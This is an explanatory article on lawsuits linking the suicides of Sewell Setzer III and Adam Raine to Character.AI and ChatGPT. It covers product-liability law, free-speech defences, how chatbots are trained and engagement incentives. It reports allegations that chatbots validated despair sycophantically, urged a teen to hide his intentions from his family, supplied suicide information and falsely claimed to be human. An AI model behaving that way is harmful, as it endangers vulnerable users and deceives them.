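# Chatbot-linked teen suicides: defective product, child-protection failure or misaligned AI

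## The two deaths and the competing explanations

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best-known one, ChatGPT, was launched by the American company OpenAI in November 2022, and by August 2025 OpenAI claimed it had more than 700 million weekly users. Teenagers quickly took to using chatbots for more than schoolwork. In July 2025 Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit concerned with children and media, found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, a chatbot used mainly for friendship, romance or role-play. Over half used one regularly, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026).

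Several families have linked a child's suicide to conversations with a chatbot. Two of these deaths prompted most of the public debate. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used an app called Character.AI, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, used ChatGPT. Both families sued. Lawyers, companies, child-safety groups and AI researchers disagree about what kind of failure the deaths represent, and some observers doubt that the technology is to blame.

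Most of what the public knows about the boys' conversations comes from the complaints that opened their families' lawsuits. A complaint sets out one side's allegations, and that side's lawyers choose which messages to quote. Garcia's case settled before trial, and the Raines' case was still pending in December 2026.

### Sewell Setzer III and Character.AI

Character.AI users exchange messages with characters, some fictional and some modelled on real people, and can create their own. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character Technologies, which makes the app, in 2021. Setzer, who lived in Orlando, downloaded the app in April 2023, according to Legal Newsline. He talked with several characters, including one that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from the television series *Game of Thrones*, and some of his conversations on the app were sexual.

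Setzer died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he had become dependent on the characters and that, shortly before his death, messages from the Daenerys character encouraged him to take his own life. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that he had also been struggling with his mental health at the time. Who is responsible for what a fictional character says on such an app is a separate dispute.

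Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024 in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida. Her lawyers, from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, described the case as the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and strict liability, which makes a company responsible for harm from a defective product without proof that it was careless.

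Google was involved because of its ties to the founders, Shazeer and De Freitas. In August 2024 it rehired them and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. Lawyers for the families argue that the two men had developed the underlying technology at Google, while working on its conversational model LaMDA, and left in 2021 after Google refused to release a chatbot they had built.

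In May 2025 Judge Anne C. Conway let most of Garcia's claims go forward. That September Garcia (2025) gave her account to the US Senate, where she objected, among other things, to a chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. Nolan reports that some of the families' lawyers worried that a sudden cut-off might hurt young people who had come to depend on the app.

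On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Google and Character.AI had agreed to settle with Garcia. Conway dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask her to reopen the case. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas who had brought similar suits against the companies also reached settlements in principle. Garcia's agreement was still incomplete in late February, when an Orlando law firm was claiming a share of the fees, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The case never reached a jury, so Garcia's allegations remain unproven.

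### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for help with schoolwork in September 2024. The version he used ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May. Within a few months he was writing to it about his mental health, and his parents allege that in December he told it he was thinking about suicide. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025.

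His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, drew on his chat logs for a 39-page complaint, summarised in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025). They allege that ChatGPT made their son psychologically dependent on it, drew him away from his family, urged him to hide his intentions from them, and gave him practical information about suicide. By their count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot 1,275 times, about six times as often. ChatGPT sometimes referred him to crisis services but often did not, according to the complaint as reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025).

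On 26 August 2025 the Raines filed suit in California's San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and employees and investors they had yet to identify. They claimed strict liability for defective design and failure to warn, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death. Besides damages, they asked the court to order age verification, parental controls and the deletion of models that OpenAI had trained on conversations with Adam and other minors without proper safeguards. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told *Fortune* that the trial would be about whether OpenAI had rushed "a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to beat its competitors.

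In a blog post the same day, OpenAI conceded that its systems "can fall short" and described planned improvements, including easier access to emergency services. It later denied in court that its product was responsible for Adam's death.

### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

On 6 November 2025 the two legal groups that had represented Garcia filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, one of them with a third firm. They then asked the courts to coordinate these seven with the Raines' case. Under California procedure, one judge can take charge of lawsuits that share questions of fact or law but sit in different counties, so that lawyers need not question the same witnesses repeatedly and judges do not issue conflicting rulings. Each family keeps its own lawsuit, and the trials can still take place separately.

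OpenAI supported the petition to coordinate the cases. The Raines, by then without the Tech Justice Law Project, opposed it. Judge Stephen M. Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists twelve cases, including Raine, under the title ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). Murphy also paused all twelve until a coordinating judge could take over.

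Adam's case thus became part of a group that mostly concerned adults. Of the eight cases in the original request, five involved the death of someone aged between 16 and 48, and only two of the dead, Adam Raine and the 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, were minors. The other three cases were brought by living adults who attributed delusions to their use of ChatGPT. The plaintiffs in all eight cases blamed GPT-4o and described much the same features: a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, replies that pressed the user to carry on, and constant availability. They also complained of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's good.

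The group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family is the Habibs, whose son Mathias died in April 2026 at 15. His father told the broadcaster KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that the chatbot had led Mathias to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer.

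Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states did the same on 14 October, mainly alleging that the company had made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Nine state courts will therefore consider many of the same claims in parallel, in addition to the private suits in San Francisco.

The main events, in order:

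- April 2023: Setzer downloads Character.AI.
- February 2024: Setzer dies, aged 14.
- 22 October 2024: Garcia files her complaint against Character Technologies, its founders and Google.
- 11 April 2025: Raine dies, aged 16.
- 21 May 2025: Judge Conway allows most of Garcia's claims to proceed.
- 26 August 2025: Raine's parents sue OpenAI and Altman.
- October 2025: Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s.
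- 6 November 2025: lawyers file seven further suits against OpenAI in California.
- 7 January 2026: Google and Character.AI agree to settle with Garcia.
- 3 February 2026: Judge Murphy coordinates twelve ChatGPT cases, Raine's included.
- 14 October 2026: eight state attorneys general sue OpenAI.
- 1 December 2026: the coordinated cases number 33.

### How a chatbot is made

Much of the disagreement is about which step in building a chatbot went wrong, so readers need to know the main steps. Character.AI and ChatGPT have different purposes, but companies across the industry build chatbots in broadly the same way.

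The core of a chatbot is a language model, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. To train it, engineers run it over an enormous collection of books, web pages and other writing. At each point they adjust the numbers slightly so that the fragment that actually came next would have received a higher probability. To produce text, the program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the end and repeats. After this training alone, a model will continue almost any text, whether a recipe, a quarrel or a tragic romance, in the style in which it began. It is not reliably helpful or careful.

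Developers give it such habits in a second stage. They train it further on example conversations in which the replies have the qualities they want, so that it comes to answer questions in the manner of an assistant. Next comes human feedback training, which adjusts a model so that it produces more of the answers people rate highly; engineers usually call it RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its standard form, raters see two answers to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to give every answer a score *r*, and it does so on the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

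$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If replies A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores two points higher, the chance is about 88%. The developers then adjust the chatbot toward answers with high scores, usually with some penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. The scores reflect only what the raters could judge, and a rater who compares two replies to a single message can't see how a person fares after months of such replies.

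The third ingredient is written instructions. Before a conversation starts, the company adds a text, normally hidden from the user, with directions on tone, subject matter and limits. This text strongly shapes the persona, the character that the chatbot presents. On Character.AI, the person who invents a character also writes a description of it, which is how a general-purpose model can speak as a queen from a television series. OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave, and uses it as a guide in training.

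The model's numbers stay fixed during a conversation. Each time the user sends a message, the program gives the model the instructions and as much of the conversation as will fit, and the model produces the next reply from these. A long conversation therefore has a large influence on the next reply. Some products add a memory, a file of notes from earlier chats that the program inserts into later ones. According to the Raines' complaint, ChatGPT's memory held a note that Adam was 16.

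Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful output. Developers build some into the model by training it to decline certain requests, or to answer signs of suicidal thinking with sympathy and the number of a crisis line, which in the United States is 988 for calls and texts. A trained refusal is a strong tendency, but like the model's other tendencies it can fail in an unusual context. Outside the model, a separate filter can scan each message and estimate the probability that it concerns self-harm. The company decides whether a high estimate leads to a warning, a block, an alert to a human reviewer, or nothing.

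In the Raine case, the parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged messages for self-harm content but that no flag ended the conversation. The complaint, as Hendrix summarises it, lists 377 flagged messages, 23 of them flagged with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025. The parents also allege that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material automatically and chose not to use such blocking here, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports.

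### What a frame is, and the five on offer

People who accept all of these facts can still interpret them very differently. The political scientist Robert Entman gave a widely used account of how this happens in a 1993 article, *Framing*. For Entman, to frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy. One of his examples was the Cold War. American officials and newspapers that saw a foreign civil war through that frame took the war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, godless aggression as the moral offence and American support for the other side as the remedy. Someone who saw the same war as a revolt of landless farmers would have differed on all four points, even if they agreed on what had happened.

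A frame need not contain all four elements, and its effect depends partly on what it leaves out. For the chatbot deaths, the moral judgement is mostly about who is to blame.

Most of the competing explanations come from five groups. The plaintiffs are the families and their lawyers. When Garcia filed her suit, Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, said that with Character.AI "the platform itself is the predator". The developers are OpenAI, Character Technologies and, through its ties to Character Technologies, Google. Child-safety advocates are organisations and parents who campaign to protect minors online. Alignment researchers study misalignment, a gap between what a model's training has made it do or pursue and what its developers or users intend. The sceptics are a looser group. Some suspect a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the evidence for a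 supposed threat. Others worry chiefly about free expression. The civil-liberties group FIRE objects in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

| Group | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs | An unsafe product | Deliberate design choices | The company put growth before safety | Damages and redesign |
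| Developers | A vulnerable user in crisis | Misuse and weakened safeguards | A tragedy without legal fault | Stronger safeguards |
| Child-safety advocates | Minors on products unfit for them | Missing age checks and limits | Companies neglected a duty to children | Age limits and parental controls |
| Alignment researchers | A model that validated despair | Training that rewarded approval | Release outran understanding | Better training and testing |
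| Sceptics | Alarm ahead of the evidence | Public fear of a new medium | Blame falls too quickly on technology | More research, protection for speech |

The explanations overlap more in court than on paper. The Raines' complaint alone combines three of them. It alleges that ChatGPT is defective, attributes the defect partly to sycophancy, which alignment researchers regard as a product of training, and asks for the age checks and parental controls that child-safety advocates want. OpenAI promised stronger safeguards on the day the Raines sued and later denied responsibility for Adam's death. A plaintiff or a company can easily adopt a remedy associated with another explanation, but agreeing on the cause is harder because a court that has to assign liability must decide what caused the death.

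## The claim that the chatbot was a defective product

Both families' lawyers relied heavily on product liability, the branch of law that lets a person hurt by a product, such as a car or a drug, sue the company that made it. The first four claims in *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc., Complaint* are product liability claims. This approach suits grieving parents because they do not have to show that anyone at the company wished their child harm. Its weakness is that judges developed these rules for physical objects, while any harm a chatbot did to Sewell Setzer or Adam Raine came through words.

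### Defects, warnings and carelessness

American law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a mistake in one unit, such as a bottle with a cracked neck. A design defect is a danger in the plan, so it is present in every unit. Failure to warn means selling a product, even a well-made one, without telling buyers about a danger they needed to know of. The chatbot lawsuits allege design defects and failure to warn.

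A plaintiff can claim bad design or failure to warn under either strict liability or negligence. Under strict liability, the company is liable if its product was defective and the defect caused the injury, however careful the company was. Under negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable company would have done, and so caused the injury. The Raines pleaded both complaints under both theories, which gave them four claims about much the same facts.

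In *Social Media Cases* (2023), a ruling on claims that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had addicted children, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court explained where strict liability came from. People used to buy goods from the craftsman who made them. Once factories took over, the buyer usually had a contract only with a shop, and an injured buyer could rarely find out which step in the factory had gone wrong. Courts responded by making manufacturers pay for harm from defects regardless of fault, because manufacturers were better placed than customers to prevent the harm and to insure against it.

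A failure-to-warn claim also requires that someone would have heeded the warning. In Florida, a plaintiff who ignored the label or already knew the danger cannot win on this ground. Setzer used the app, but his mother brought the suit, and the defendants objected that she had not shown any habit of reading warnings or restricting his devices. She replied that she would have kept him off the app if she had known its dangers. Judge Anne Conway found that enough for the claim to proceed.

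### Testing one feature for a design defect

California juries can find a design defective under either of two tests. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected when used, or misused in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the design is defective unless the maker proves that its benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had.

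The feature in dispute could be that a chatbot never ends a conversation about suicide. The Raines allege something close to this, that no flag on Adam's messages ever ended a conversation.

The parents have an intuitive case under the consumer expectations test. A family that lets a 16-year-old use a program for schoolwork does not expect it to discuss suicide with him for months. But people use ChatGPT for many purposes, and a lonely adult may expect it to keep responding and may feel rejected if it suddenly ends the conversation. The product is also so new that ordinary users may have no settled expectations of it. The California Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the test applies only when jurors can judge from everyday experience how safe a product should be. OpenAI could argue that people cannot yet judge from everyday experience how a chatbot should behave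 in a crisis.

The risk-benefit test depends on the alternative design. A hard stop looks feasible, because the filter that flagged Adam's messages already existed and the Raines say that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material. The drawback is false alarms. A hard stop that wrongly cut off one in a thousand of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users would cut off 700,000 people, including students writing about *Romeo and Juliet* and people the conversation was helping. A higher threshold would reduce that number but miss more people in danger. Even in Adam's case, the filter assigned high confidence to only a small share of the messages it flagged. The flags on Adam, who was in fact at risk, also don't show how often the filter would wrongly flag other users. A jury would need that rate from OpenAI's records.

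The company would also have to explain why it did not choose an intermediate design. It could have refused to continue on that subject while leaving the rest of the program open, passed the conversation to a human reviewer, or alerted a parent. These alternatives seem to be the plaintiffs' strongest argument, since each keeps most of the benefit of a sympathetic program and removes some of the danger. Under either test, the plaintiffs must still prove that the design caused the death, which is a separate and harder task.

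### The plaintiffs' argument

Put in order, the argument has four premises:

1. A chatbot is a product, at least where the complaint concerns how the company built it.
2. Particular features of its design made it unreasonably dangerous.
3. The company could foresee the danger.
4. The law does not excuse the company on the ground that the chatbot's output is protected speech or somebody else's content.

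If these hold, and a jury also finds that the features caused the death, the company is liable.

The features differ somewhat between the two companies. Garcia objected to how human Character.AI's characters were made to seem. According to her complaint, as Conway's order recounts it, they stuttered to convey nervousness, wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", displayed the moving dots that messaging apps use when a person is typing, and often insisted, when asked, that they were real people. She also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and did not let them exclude indecent content. The ChatGPT plaintiffs put more weight on memory and sycophancy. In their petition for coordination, included in the papers for the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), they add that ChatGPT often fails to recognise acute distress or delusions.

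To show that the harm was foreseeable, Garcia pointed out that Google had refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had also warned that users might read too much meaning into such a program's output. The Raines could point to OpenAI's own flags, which they treat as proof that the company was able to see what was happening to Adam.

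In a sentence of their complaint quoted by Bloomberg Law, Adam's parents allege that his death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of "deliberate design choices". They also allege that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated whatever he expressed, according to Courthouse News. The distinction matters legally because OpenAI could describe a death caused by a malfunction as a freak event that no reasonable design would have prevented, whereas validation built into the design would have exposed every user to the same danger. Strict liability does not require the design choices to have been deliberate, though, so the parents could win without proving that they were.

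### Judge Conway's order

The only detailed ruling on the argument so far is Conway's 49-page order of 21 May 2025 in Garcia's case. The defendants had asked Conway to dismiss the suit. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the order contains no findings about what Character.AI did to Setzer.

*Is it a product?* Florida follows section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts, a 1965 summary of the law. The section gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. Conway noted that courts generally refuse to treat ideas, images and words as products. Courts have disagreed about online platforms. She found two Florida cases useful. In one, a person struck by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's ride-hailing app had distracted the driver, and a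 state trial judge held that the app was a product. In the other, a magistrate judge recommended treating the dating app Grindr as a product because the plaintiff blamed the company's design choices, including its decision not to detect users' ages. The parties ended the case before the trial judge could adopt the recommendation.

Conway then separated Garcia's complaints about content (the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide) from those about design (the missing age check, the missing reporting tools and the human mannerisms). She held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She added that Setzer's harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. This allows a plaintiff to present the conversations as a result of the defect, though not as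 the defect itself.

The defendants argued that the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred every claim because users had a right to receive what the characters wrote. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert the rights of its young male customers. However, she declined to hold that the characters' output was speech. The defendants had compared the characters to computer-controlled figures in video games and to people on social media, both of which have constitutional protection, but in her view they had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) were expressive in the same way.

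Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about content moderation. Barrett had asked whether a company still makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI tool decide what to remove. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like this situation, and said she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage". Her ruling left open whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

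The defendants argued that they had no duty to prevent a suicide, because Florida normally imposes that duty only on those who have custody of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of her son. But Florida law also requires anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others to take precautions against it, and Conway found a duty on that basis. She held that the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it.

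Conway also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that the app's model came from Google, that the company supplied computing services the app could not have run without, and that it knew from internal research that the underlying technology was dangerous. If true, this would make Google liable as the maker of a defective component and for aiding the startup's wrongdoing. Conway postponed the decision on Shazeer and De Freitas. She let Garcia gather evidence on whether a Florida court had authority over them and invited them to renew their objection in 90 days.

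Conway dismissed one of Garcia's claims, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, without permission to amend it. Florida law requires outrageous conduct for such a claim, which in Conway's earlier decisions typically meant offensive physical contact, and everything here had happened online. The conduct was also directed at Setzer rather than at Garcia, his mother, who had not been present. Claims for unfair trade practices and unjust enrichment survived, as did one based on a Florida law against simulating sexual acts online for a child under 16.

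### Objections to the order

Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately, which a federal court can allow when an important and debatable legal question might decide a case. FIRE filed a brief in support, arguing that the First Amendment should protect expression people make with AI as it protects expression they make with other tools. It also argued that the question was too important to wait years for a trial to end. The case settled in January 2026 before any appeals court had answered the question.

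The law professor Eric Goldman attacked the order in more detail in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argued that words strung together are speech by definition and that the real question is who the speaker is. He blamed the defendants for part of the confusion, because they had avoided saying who published the characters' words by relying on users' right to listen. This left their strongest argument unused and put them in the awkward position of defending an allegedly addicted boy's right to keep receiving the messages that harmed him. Goldman also noted that Barrett's opinion was weak support, because she wrote for herself alone and only raised questions.

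Goldman's most serious objection is that no line can be drawn between the app and the ideas in it, because nobody can say what is wrong with the app without describing what it communicates, and because a developer's design choices are themselves a form of expression.

The strength of this argument depends on the feature. A lawyer can describe a missing age check, report button or hard stop without quoting any messages, though the filter that triggers a hard stop would have to read them. Human mannerisms are harder to separate from the messages, because a stutter in a text message is itself text. Sycophancy is harder still, because a lawyer has to show a jury what the chatbot wrote and argue that it should have written something else. The ChatGPT plaintiffs rely on sycophancy more than Garcia did, so a judge who applied Conway's line to them might well allow the claims about memory and missing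 cut-offs but hesitate over the sycophancy claim, which most people find the most disturbing.

He also argued that a court could not call an app defective for lacking age checks if the Constitution barred the government from requiring them. That argument lost some force a month after Conway's order, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring websites with a large share of sexual material to verify their visitors' ages (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, June 2025). The decision concerned pornography and did not settle whether a state could require the same of a general-purpose chatbot, but it makes a blanket constitutional ban on age-check requirements hard to defend.

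Finally, Goldman worried about the ruling on Google. If the supplier of a model can be strictly liable for whatever another company builds with it, suppliers may stop letting others build on their models, which would concentrate the industry. Conway's reasoning was somewhat narrower, since it rested on allegations that Google had contributed technology and tailored its computing services to Character Technologies. A company that merely sold access to a standard model on standard terms could argue that its case was different, though it would probably have to do so in court.

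Garcia's lawyers had answered several of these points before Conway ruled. They argued that an app doesn't have to be either a product or a service, because it can have some aspects of a service and many of a product. They also argued that text produced without any intention to express something is not speech. Conway accepted something like the first argument but did not adopt the second. She agreed with the defendants that the lawyers' proposed test of intent is meant for cases about conduct, such as burning a flag.

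After the ruling, Meetali Jain said in a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that worked with Garcia's legal team, that a federal judge had recognised a grieving mother's right to hold companies accountable for "marketing a defective product". That fairly describes the claims that survived. Her organisation, Tech Justice Law, was less accurate when it listed among the order's results that the two founders were subject to the court's jurisdiction, a question Conway had expressly left for later.

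### Section 230 and content from third parties

Technology companies have usually defended themselves against suits like these with Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. Conway's order does not discuss Section 230, and the defendants relied mainly on other arguments.

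The likely reason is that a chatbot company has trouble identifying another provider of the content. Kuhl summarised the case law as allowing a service to be held liable for its own speech, subject to the First Amendment. ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model. The company could point out that the model learned from other people's writing and responds to what the user types, but a court that accepted this as a defence would have to treat a newly composed sentence as information somebody else had provided, which stretches the words of the statute.

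Character.AI has a slightly better argument because users write the descriptions of many of its characters. Garcia anticipated this argument by alleging that such characters still depend mainly on the company's programming and training data.

Section 230 has limits that help the plaintiffs even where outside content played a part. It does not block a claim merely because the harm would not have happened without that content. The court asks whether the claim seeks to hold the company liable for publishing it. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents whose sons had died in a crash sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, because the complaint was about the feature and not about anything the boys had posted. The chatbot plaintiffs frame their claims the same way, following the model of the social media cases.

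The companies' First Amendment and Section 230 defences are difficult to combine. The First Amendment defence is strongest if a company says that the chatbot's output is its own expression, but to invoke Section 230 it has to say that the output came from somebody else.

### Product or service in California

Garcia's case offers limited help to the families suing OpenAI. Conway, a federal trial judge in Orlando, applied Florida law, and her ruling does not bind California judges. The most developed California ruling on a similar question went the other way. In October 2023, Judge Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court held that social media platforms are not products under product liability law, but that the young plaintiffs could still sue for negligence.

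Kuhl first observed that a platform is intangible, but she did not treat that as decisive, because Californian courts had applied strict liability to electricity and to navigation charts that omitted the highest ground near an airport. However, an error in a chart is the same for every pilot who buys it, whereas a social media platform, on the plaintiffs' own account, tracks each user and adjusts itself to keep that user longer. The companies also dealt directly with the children, so strict liability was not needed to make a manufacturer answerable to buyers it had no dealings with.

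Kuhl then found that she could not apply the tests for a design defect. A jury knows what a lawn mower is for, but it would not know what to expect of a platform that a grandmother uses to look at family photographs, a business uses to find customers and a child uses to watch puppies. Without an agreed function, she thought, the jury could not weigh the design's benefits against its risks.

Kuhl's last reason was that the plaintiffs accused the companies of deliberate conduct. She said the features that held children's attention were not "bugs", and the plaintiffs alleged that the companies knew what those features would do. Strict liability exists to spare injured people from proving fault when fault is hard to find. In this case the alleged fault was central, so negligence was the natural way to try it. Kuhl compared using product law to forcing "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional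 hole".

Much of this applies to ChatGPT, perhaps more strongly. It deals directly with its users, has an even wider range of uses than Instagram, and produces a different reply for each person. Because the Raines insist that nothing malfunctioned, Kuhl's answer that the complaint is about conduct could also apply to their case. But everyone who uses a given version of ChatGPT uses the same model, and a trained tendency to validate the user is present in every copy. That resembles the faulty chart more than it resembles a news feed. The company also makes the chatbot's replies itself, whereas a platform mostly passes on what others have posted, so it is easier to separate the company's product from its customers' content.

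The first four claims before Kuhl were strict liability for bad design, strict liability for failure to warn, negligent design and negligent failure to warn. She threw out all four, including the two negligence claims, because the plaintiffs had based them on product law. A separate, general negligence claim survived. The Raines' first four claims have the same titles in the same order, and *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc., First Amended Complaint* kept them. A judge who followed Kuhl would probably make the parents rewrite the core of their complaint around what OpenAI's staff knew and decided. They would still have a case, but they would have to prove carelessness.

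Some of the other families have already made a second kind of claim, negligence per se, in which a plaintiff can use the breach of a safety statute as evidence of carelessness. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* lists such claims in four of the eight original cases, those over the deaths of Amaurie Lacey, Zane Shamblin, Joshua Enneking and Joseph Ceccanti. All four cite the section of California's Penal Code that makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, and the Shamblins also cite the section on manslaughter. These claims don't require ChatGPT to be a product, but they do require somebody to have acted deliberately. The plaintiffs will have to say whether that was the program, which has no legal personality, or people at OpenAI who had never heard of the victims.

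The San Francisco Superior Court named the coordinated proceeding "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", where the plaintiffs had proposed "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation", but the name does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. In his order of February 2026, Judge Murphy decided only that the cases were complex and belonged together. His pause on the cases delayed the kind of motion on which Conway and Kuhl had ruled. The question has since passed to Judge Ethan Schulman, and no ruling by him on it was widely known by early December 2026. On 1 December KQED still described the families as learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Murphy named the state's First Appellate District as the reviewing court, so an appeal from Schulman's decision could give California its first binding answer for chatbots.

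In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, one for the family of Mathias Habib and two for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works. In the announcement's headline, it accuses OpenAI of negligence.

### Verdicts and bills

The social media litigation has since shown that plaintiffs can win without a product liability claim. In March 2026, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* called the verdict a landmark and noted that thousands of similar suits were pending in the state, but still argued that California should extend product liability to platform features, as its courts had once modernised the law for factory goods. The verdict doesn't bind juries in chatbot cases, but it suggests that jurors will accept a company's design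 choices as a ground for liability, which is what the Raines most need to establish.

State governments have drawn similar conclusions. In August 2026, Meta reached a large settlement over teenagers' use of its platforms. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, and Bernard and Hendrix observed that many of their claims resemble those Meta had just resolved. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages.

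Morrison Foerster, a law firm that advises technology companies, had already predicted in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* that Conway's order would lead plaintiffs to try to extend strict liability to other kinds of software.

Legislators could settle whether chatbots are products more quickly than the courts. US senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would declare AI systems to be products and let people sue their developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. Even if it became law, the First Amendment objection would remain, because Congress cannot override the Constitution.

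The European Union has gone further. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product and covers death and medically recognised psychological injury. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. But under the directive, information is not a product, which preserves a version of the distinction that Goldman considers unworkable. European courts may therefore also have to decide whether a chatbot's fatal advice was a software defect or only information.

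## The claim that the pursuit of engagement was to blame

A jury could find a chatbot defective without knowing why its maker built it that way, but the plaintiffs also offer a motive. They allege that the companies put keeping people talking ahead of safety. A company's commercial reason to make people use its product more often or for longer is called an engagement incentive. Newer lawsuits repeat the allegation. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which concerns the death of Alice Carrier, alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to keep users "hooked and engaged".

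### Profit, design and training

People who argue this often treat three claims as one: that the company profits from longer use, that it designed features to lengthen use, and that it trained the model on a signal that rewards longer use. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence, and proving one does not prove the others.

The profit claim depends on what the company sells. With advertising the link is direct. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers can pay by views or by clicks, so a longer session gives the company more chances to charge. The ads help fund the free tier and a cheap one called Go, as OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* explains, and customers can avoid them by paying for Plus or Pro. But ChatGPT had no ads when Adam Raine used it, and he had a Plus subscription, which costs a flat monthly fee. The value of such a customer is roughly

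$$V = (p - cn) \times T$$

where *p* is the monthly price, *c* the cost of answering one message, *n* the number of messages a month and *T* the number of months the customer stays. Suppose the price is $20 and each message costs a tenth of a cent. A person who sends 30 messages a day leaves the company about $19 a month, and a person who sends 300 leaves it $11. The heavy user is worth more only if he stays subscribed at least 1.7 times as long. A subscription business therefore wants people to come back and keep paying, and gains from marathon sessions only if they have that effect.

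Longer use can also make money for a company indirectly, because conversations supply training data and large user numbers impress investors. The Raines point out in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year.

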